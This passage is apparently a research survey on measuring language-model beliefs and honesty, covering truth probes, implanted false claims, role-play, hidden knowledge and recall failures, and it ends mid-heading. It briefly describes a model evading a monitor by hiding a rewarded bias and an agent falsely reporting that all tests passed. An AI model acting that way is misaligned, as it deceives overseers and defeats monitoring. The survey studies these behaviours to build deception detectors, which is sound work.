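Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the model's behavior. Suppose a user who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model uses this state, it should now recommend the newspaper. Such predictions are harder when the model's goals are unknown, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but use them to say different things.

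If researchers trying to detect dishonesty choose a probe only because its readings match the facts, the probe may track what is true instead of what the model believes. They also need to test it on cases where the model is sincerely wrong, to check that its readings follow the model's error.

Slocum and colleagues tested ordinary truth probes on false claims that they had put into Llama 3.3 70B through a persuasive system prompt. The probes tended to classify the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, except when the falsehoods were the most blatant. Yet the model often abandoned those claims in debate. Probing a model and challenging it can therefore give different results about whether it believes a claim.

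The researchers also trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents. Even when a probe succeeds, that does not prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods. One probe, for example, relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, which may reflect the style of the invented documents more than any doubt about their content.

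### One number behind many decisions

Smolin and Wilder avoid the question of where a belief is stored. They ask whether a model behaves as if it had a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. Their three tasks were to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each of 500 cases per task, they collected 16 outputs from separate prompts:

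- one numerical probability
- two judgements on five-point scales
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- twelve decisions with stated rules: four probability thresholds, four bets and four pairs of costs for the two kinds of error

The rules came in sets that shared a probability threshold. In one set, the first prompt's rule was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. The second prompt offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. In the third prompt, a missed case counted as twice as bad as a needless screening. A consistent agent that cares only about average results would make the same decision in all three.

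The researchers' statistical model assumes that z is the only thing connecting the 16 outputs for a case. The reported probability varies around z, and the chance of saying yes to decision j rises with z:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)), and α_j and β_j are fitted to each kind of decision. The researchers estimated z for new cases from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values on the same scale.

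The most capable of the nine language models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate on a task or type of rule left out when fitting the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Wording also affected weaker models more, and they often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

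These results support asking models directly what they believe. For the best models, the single numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. The results also count against the view that a model's replies are too inconsistent to reveal any belief, at least for capable models and one-off decisions of this kind.

These results do not show that z exists as a state inside the network. A simple program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with the stated threshold would do very well on the kidney task, and few people would say that it had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Coherence also does not establish honesty. The prompts gave the models no reason to lie, and a model that understated every patient's risk in all 16 outputs could still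 score well, because the inferred z would match the understated risks.

### Models that play a role

A model told to be Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible "aether", as scientists of Darwin's time believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a model also comes to represent the claim as true. They used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras, and set up each role in several ways. The lightest methods were prompting and fine-tuning on 300 replies in character. A heavier method, here called character training, taught the model a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then had it describe itself in that role.

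For comparison, the study included a model with "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, leads to bad behaviour in general. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
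|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and light fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true. After fine-tuning, it nearly always answered questions about who it was in character, but it usually withdrew a false claim when told that many experts disagreed, often while staying in the role. A role given this way therefore leads the model to misreport its beliefs, but harmlessly, as an actor does. Character training produced some of the signs of a changed belief, so a false statement from a model trained this way may be closer to an honest mistake.

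The last row uses different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the character-trained models defended their claims about as often as the misaligned one, while their probe scores rose less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the probes may respond to how plausible or likely a statement is, and outdated scientific beliefs sound more plausible than most falsehoods. When challenged, models were more likely to defend individual statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

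These findings seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did change the outputs of truth probes. The difference may arise because they chose the most convincing of 20 prompts arguing that a claim was true, while the role-playing prompts described a person who had believed it. A model can accept that the person believed the claim without believing it itself.

A line spoken in a role may not be an assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. Someone who reads the first half aloud from a worksheet isn't presented as believing it, so the absurdity disappears. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found that language models accepted sentences like Moore's more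 often when a fictional speaker was reading aloud instead of asserting, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

However, the models seem to apply a learned rule about the paradox, and the study asked them to judge someone else's words. The study doesn't show that a model treats its own lines in a role as recitation. If a model does treat them that way, comparing those lines with its beliefs is a poor way to measure its honesty.

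### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their view can change as they do so. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from part of their reasoning. They compared the probes with another language model that read the same text and judged whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

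On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes improved gradually, roughly in step with the text for DeepSeek-R1 and less closely for GPT-OSS. A model can thus write as if it were undecided when its answer is already settled. But the written doubts were not random, since the models changed course or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in confidence. The two did not always happen at the same moment.

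These probes predict what the model will answer, so if it were planning to lie, they would presumably predict the lie. This hardly matters for exam questions, where the model has no reason to deceive, but it means the probes can't serve as a general measure of belief.

Different runs of the same model can also reach different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. The question of what "the model" believes may therefore have no single answer, because the belief belongs partly to a particular run.

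A test that measures a model's belief in a separate conversation would record a lie if the model reasoned its way to a new view under a pressured prompt and stated it sincerely. MASK's consistency check reduces this risk, but it compares answers from other runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the model's reasoning as part of the context, so the relevant belief is the one the model holds when it starts its reply. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

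### The shortage of confident labels

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that there are too few such examples for the most dangerous kind of deception, in which a system deliberately creates a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. One reason is that simpler causes can produce similar behaviour. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks.

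The same doubt arises about a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries of those applicants.

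Role-play and prompts that change beliefs make it harder to tell what a language model believes, but it would be hard even without them. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals. In ordinary conversation, it also produces only text, so if two of its statements contradict each other, there may be no other action to show which one it believed.

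A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it doesn't believe what it says, because it states outright that it intends to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases might only recognise talk of deception, and fail on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

The best reply is to use a less demanding definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues label knowing falsehoods rather than intent, and take their training examples mainly from replies that contradict something established earlier in the conversation. Anyone can check such a label by reading the transcript. Claude Fable 5 checked the labels against a similar definition, and the estimated error rate was 0.74%.

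That is good evidence that people and models can apply the definition consistently, but weaker evidence about belief, because almost none of the transcripts came from the models whose hidden states the researchers then studied. Smith and colleagues had anticipated the move from deception to known falsehoods, and pointed out that reflexes, role-play and shifting beliefs cause problems there too. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they avoid many of these problems but not all.

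Researchers can also get labels by training a model to hold a known belief, provided they check whether the training worked. Agents offer a third source of evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. Suppose an agent reports that every software test passed and then, without being asked, starts repairing the one that failed. The repair is evidence that the agent believed the test had failed, and this evidence doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself. Smith and colleagues consider such cases promising, but warn that realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations. For instance, the agent might have reread the log only after making its report. Researchers would have to rule out such explanations case by case, so they can probably collect some trustworthy labels, but not quickly or in large numbers.

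## Knowledge found inside a model but missing from its answers

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a probe can pick out the right one from its hidden states. Researchers call this latent or hidden knowledge, meaning information they can recover from a model but that its ordinary answers do not express. The wrong answer resembles a misreport because it seems to contradict information in the model, but nobody in these experiments pressures the model or gives it a reason to mislead. If the model gave the wrong answer consistently, MASK would count that answer as its belief and would not classify it as dishonest. Calling the answer a misreport requires grounds for thinking that the hidden states are a better guide to the model's belief than its answers are.

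### Choosing among thirty answers

In an early experiment, described in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four small models to predict whether an answer was right. The probes worked best on hidden states from the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for one Mistral model reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

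The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question, including those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The probe helped most where the model's own output showed no preference for the right answer, and hardly helped on questions the model mostly got right.

When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the probe rarely did better than the output probabilities alone, unless the two sets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. This is evidence against the idea that models have a single internal signal for truth.

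### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A probe can recognise a wrong answer even if the model has no idea what the right one is. It might, for instance, detect signs of uncertainty that appear whenever a question mentions an unfamiliar name. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore define knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. Let A be the set of correct answers, including different wordings, and W a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S uses the model to give every answer a number. The model's knowledge of question q, according to S, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

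K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|), for a in A and w in W

K works like an AUROC computed for a single question, so a probe cannot raise it by telling easy questions from hard ones. When K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and the researchers treat this as full knowledge.

An external scoring function can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by more than chance would explain. The following scores are invented.

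| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Correct? | Probability of generating it (external) | Probe score (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. By the external score, "Canberra" scores above "Melbourne" and "Perth" but below "Sydney", and "The city of Canberra" scores below all three, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By the probe's score, both correct answers rank above all three wrong ones, so K is 1, even though this model would most often answer "Sydney".

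Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge possible answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

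However, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. Read as probabilities, these scores mean that each answer was more likely to be wrong than right. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a perfect K without being confident in any answer.

### How much knowledge stays hidden

The full study tested three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. These questions are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another model mark them. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it had not come up.

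The probe was trained on separate questions that the model had answered correctly, with each right answer paired with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the training set had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to tell known questions from unknown ones instead of right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers compared the probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's judgement when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe gave a higher average K than all three for every model and type of question. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so if the best external score gave an average K of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7.

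For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such knowledge is hard to use. The model's default answers were 21.2% accurate, and letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy to only 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

This is good evidence that the hidden states of these models contain more about the facts than the three external scores show. It doesn't meet the definition, which requires the probe to beat every external function, including ones nobody has tried. The choice of external score made a large difference for Llama, whose gap was small mainly because it was much better at judging answers than at generating them. Better questions might bring out more of the other models' knowledge.

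### Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it when producing text. Probes cannot establish this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether it affects the output.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that probes can read information from a network's hidden states that the network doesn't use. In small networks that process nested brackets, probes could read how deeply nested a position was, a measure of distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the parts of the hidden states that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's access to the bracket that had to close next made performance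 collapse.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common test of whether a model uses the information a probe reads. Researchers find the direction in hidden states that the probe reads, remove it, and measure how much the model's performance changes. They can also check whether the probe is just memorising words by giving the words random labels. If the probe learns these labels equally well, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of what the model represents.

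Information in a model's hidden states can go unused because the model converts those states into word scores in a fixed way. When it chooses between two words, the difference between their scores is (w₁ − w₂)·h, where h is the last hidden state and w₁ and w₂ are the output weights for the two words. The choice therefore depends only on h's component along w₁ − w₂, while a probe can learn any direction that separates right from wrong. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports an example from the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before its output reflected this.

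The same kind of gap appears in wrong answers. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), several values were candidates for the answer. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer found the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper describes such values as "present but not used". That description fits the wrong answers, but a value that is not used fails Herrmann and Levinstein's test for belief, at least on those trials.

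### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as a reversed claim. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures that were not in its training data.

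The researchers then looked at the margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Without any probe, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, so the model answered YES even when the conclusion was invalid.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1 (invented figures). The model answers YES to all four, even though the valid conclusions have the higher margins. If it answered YES only when the margin was above 3, it would get all four right. Villuri and colleagues applied the same correction to the real margins. They fitted one threshold on 29 argument structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt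 had nearly the same effect. It lowered the average margin almost to zero, left the order of the margins largely unchanged, and also raised accuracy to about 81%.

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three situations.

| Situation | Does the margin separate right from wrong? | Does the probe? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Move the threshold |
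| Concealed | No | Yes | Read or change the hidden states |
| Absent | No | No | None that uses information a probe can find |

"Concealed" describes where the information is and doesn't imply an intention to hide it. The small model was mostly miscalibrated, though the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin suggests some concealment too. The lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. When the models could write freely, the 8-billion version was still less accurate than the 4-billion version, at 84.8% against 93.2%, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

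A second task shows that the method does not always find knowledge. The model read a series of moves by an ant on a grid and had to check a claim about where the ant ended up. After four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little knowledge to find. After two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer but its output barely reflected it.

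Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the score was only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. So the model had computed something about the argument itself, at least in those cases.

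### Whether output scores explain the rest

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. One of their external scores was very close to the margin, since it compared the model's scores for "correct" and "incorrect", and the probe still outperformed it by 57% in Gemma. Villuri and colleagues have good evidence that output scores contain most of the recoverable information in their logic task, but they did not test recall of obscure facts. Their tasks were artificial, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

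Their other criticism concerns probes on text that a model has written itself. When models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.95 to 0.97, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes, because the model often failed by writing fragments. Fragments are visible in the text, so a probe that detects them has not found hidden knowledge. This objection is weaker against the *Inside-Out* study, where most answers were short names.

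Output probabilities can also contain the right answer to a factual question that the model gets wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", for a total of 0.490. The most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.312, which starts a wrong answer.

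Across nine models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers were ones where the model gave a correct first token a probability of at least 0.2, and this share grew with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". These cases are weaker evidence that the model knew the answer, because the probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine all along. Cases where the model chose a wrong first token despite the probability on a correct one are clearer evidence, but they made up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

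### Whether the knowledge belongs to the model

A probe might predict a model's mistakes by detecting questions that are hard for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) by training probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. For each of three models of similar size, they compared a probe on that model's own hidden states with probes on other models' hidden states as they read the same question.

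On maths questions, other models' hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. The same was true of factual questions for two of the three models. This could mean that a model's hidden states contain no special information about its own success. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict another's.

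The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than any other model's did. On maths questions they still had no advantage, perhaps because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in what a particular model remembers.

The factual advantage of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a version of the test with a fourth, larger model, Gemma's own hidden states beat the best alternative on trivia questions by 0.034, or 6.8% of that distance. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, both close to guessing. They are averages over layers, and with the best layer the advantage rose to 0.081. So there is some information specific to the model, but it predicts only weakly on these questions.

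Much of the signal also seems to reflect how familiar the subject is. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that, for probes that judge answers, the signal depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and more on patterns in the written answer when it doesn't. A probe can therefore detect an error even when the model doesn't contain the right answer.

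None of this refutes the *Inside-Out* result, because predicting whether a model will succeed is different from ranking the possible answers. But it does mean that people can't conclude, as they often do, that a model knew better just because a probe predicts its errors well.

### Correct answers with unstable support

Even a correct answer may depend on a hidden state that changes with the wording of the question. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, using 4,411 factual and mathematical questions and 16 models. They rephrased each question, changed its format, added context or translated it, and recorded the hidden state just before the answer. After removing shifts that affected all questions alike, they measured how far the state had moved from that of the original question.

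The stability score is 1/(1 + d), where d is how far the state moves when a question's presentation changes, divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same type. A score of 0.5 means that changing the presentation moved the state as far as switching to a different question would. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, accuracy on new kinds of variation was 83.8% when the state was more stable and 66.3% when it was less stable. Larger models were not always more stable. Average accuracy rose from 78% to 81% between the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

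The score is a rough measure of knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 0.407 on factual questions, which corresponds to a movement of about one and a half times the distance between different facts, but its accuracy was still 81%.

Unlike most probe studies, Shi and colleagues changed the hidden states. They replaced the state for a modified question with the state for the original one. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when they used the state from a different question of the same type. This shows that late hidden states affect the answer, but states so close to the output may contain little more than the model's choice of words. Around the middle of the network, the two replacements worked about equally well (38% and 36%).

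The study also describes questions where the model's hidden state and its answer were both wrong. When asked about the television series *Zoey 101* in another language, a model changed its answer from Nickelodeon to MTV, and its hidden state moved towards facts associated with MTV. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the errors, so the examples do not show how common this is. In these cases, the wrong answer matches the model's hidden state at the time, so it looks more like an honest mistake than a misreport.

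### When the answer contradicts a belief

The model that always answered YES is the strongest candidate for a model whose answers contradict its beliefs. After four worked examples, its answers largely followed the information in its hidden states, so that information can guide what it says. If we call that information a belief, many of the model's 600 wrong answers were misreports. They were not lies in any ordinary sense, since the model kept saying YES when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and usually when they negated the question. The model already had a similar bias before post-training, so training it to please people was not the original cause. The evidence for belief is incomplete, because Villuri and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether the answers would change too.

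The case for belief is weaker for the facts that models never produced in 1,000 attempts. A probe could rank the right answer first, but the study did not show that the models used that ranking for anything. Knowledge missing from a model's answers could still qualify as belief, because a model can use a fact without stating it. If a model always named BMW as the maker of the B58 bus but ordered spare parts for it from Volvo, that would be good evidence that it believed Volvo made the bus. Slocum and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence when they tested whether models used implanted claims in related tasks. Gekhman and colleagues left knowledge of related facts out of their definition, so their results show that the information can be decoded from the models but not whether the models believe it.

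Some evidence also suggests that models are more confident in their wrong answers than in the right ones. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of errors. But when they tried many possible first letters with one Llama model, it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. We would expect this from a model that has failed to recall a fact, not from one that has recalled it and says something else.

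## Sorting wrong answers by cause: ignorance, failed recall and misreport

Three former members of the group Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money. A model that names someone else as the band's bassist may never have learned the fact (ignorance). It may have learned it but be unable to recall it in reply to this question (failed recall). Or it may be able to answer correctly but say something else because the prompt gives it a reason to (misreport under pressure). People tend to say that the model "knew better" in both of the last two cases, but failed recall has to be fixed by improving recall, and misreport by removing the pressure.

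### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated ignorance from failed recall in 13 models using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them, here the band and then the bassist.

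To test whether a model has stored the fact, the researchers give the model a context like its training text. They either ask it to continue the article from the point where Paterson's name appears, or show it the article up to that point and ask a question about the bassist. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two reverse questions ask for the band.

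Each model answered every question eight times, and another model marked the answers. The grade for question q leaves out answers that were vague or missing:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

- **Encoded:** g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tests that include the article.
- **Known:** g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

The first definition is deliberately easier to meet, because one correct answer is enough to show that the model has stored a fact, while a model that knows the fact should still answer correctly when the question's wording or direction changes. The researchers tested storage only with reasoning switched off, since a reasoning model might work out an answer it had not stored. They tested knowledge with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each.

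| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
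| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the leading models when the study appeared in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but without reasoning they could not recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. GPT-5.2 encoded slightly less, at 92%. Of the facts it got wrong even with reasoning, 72% (17.6 out of 24.4) were recall failures, so most of its errors were on facts it had encoded.

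### Where recall fails

Recall fails most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and fail only to recall it in reverse. The multiple-choice result does not quite show this, because with "Love and Money" among the options, a model can start from the band's name and check whether it leads to Paterson, which is the direction it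 learned.

Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. These models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, so reasoning did more than produce more varied guesses. The small Gemma models, which were only instructed to think step by step, became less consistent.

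In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no working out. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation therefore helped even when the text contained no reasoning, though less than real reasoning did.

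The rest of the benefit came mainly from recalling related facts. The researchers listed the facts that had come up in the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. The method can also backfire, because a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. Such an answer may match everything the model has just written, in which case it is an honest mistake caused by the attempt to remember.

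Models do not always reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a short study of four reasoning models, concludes that by default they recall less well than they could, but that they can learn to do better with training that rewards right answers. A model that fails to recall a fact under some test conditions may therefore recall it under others.

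### How far to trust the profiles

The test of storage is lenient, because the model is given about 100 words of the article on average and needs to succeed in only one of two tasks. That much context could help it guess, so the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess. The leading models still encoded nearly all of them when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.99. But all the facts came from Wikipedia, so the figures may not apply to facts that appear less often in training data.

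The test of knowledge is strict by comparison. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts counted as not known failed only on the reverse questions. A model can correctly name Love and Money's bassist every time and still have a "recall failure" for that fact because it cannot name the band when given the bassist. The profiles count facts rather than wrong answers, so the share of recall failures among ordinary wrong answers could differ.

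Earlier work separated ignorance from other errors differently. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times. They attributed an error to ignorance if the model never gave the right answer, counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right, and left out everything in between. When they then changed the prompt, the models got 4–24% of the known facts wrong. The error rates were highest when the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions, but even a request for entirely factual answers caused some errors. After such a request, Llama 3.1 8B answered that Greenland's national animal was the Arctic fox, though it had previously answered the polar bear.

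Errors on known facts were easier to correct than errors from ignorance. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance.

Kim and colleagues use the loosest test, in which a fact is accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. By this test, the right answer was accessible for 62% of the questions that two small models got wrong. But typically only about one rewording in seven worked, and a few successes among many attempts may be lucky guesses. Trying more prompts can move errors from "inaccessible" to "accessible", but never the reverse. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording, but they compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even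 when rewording changes which questions a model gets right.

Kim and colleagues also found that many apparent cases of ignorance were bluffs. Errors that no prompt corrected and that the model never hedged made up 36% of all errors. When one of the prompts allowed the model to say "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, because the model expressed doubt about most of those questions.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether a decoder reading a model's hidden states would rank the first token of the right answer above the first tokens of up to eight similar answers. Their three decoders did this for 23–43% of the questions the models failed, compared with 10–15% for a decoder trained on random labels. But all three decoders agreed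 on only 10–16% of the failed questions, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a belief.

Each study sets a different standard for what it takes to have a fact, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

| Study | A model has the fact if... | Errors despite having it |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues (2024) | all six answers to an ordinary prompt are right | 4–24% of questions on such facts, after a change of prompt |
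| Calderon and colleagues | most answers are right in at least one test that includes the source text | 72% of the facts GPT-5.2 did not know |
| Kim and colleagues | at least one prompt or setting produces the right answer | 62% of wrong answers |
| Ruscio and Thompson | a decoder finds its first token in the hidden states | 23–43% of failures |

### Whether a failed recall is a misreport

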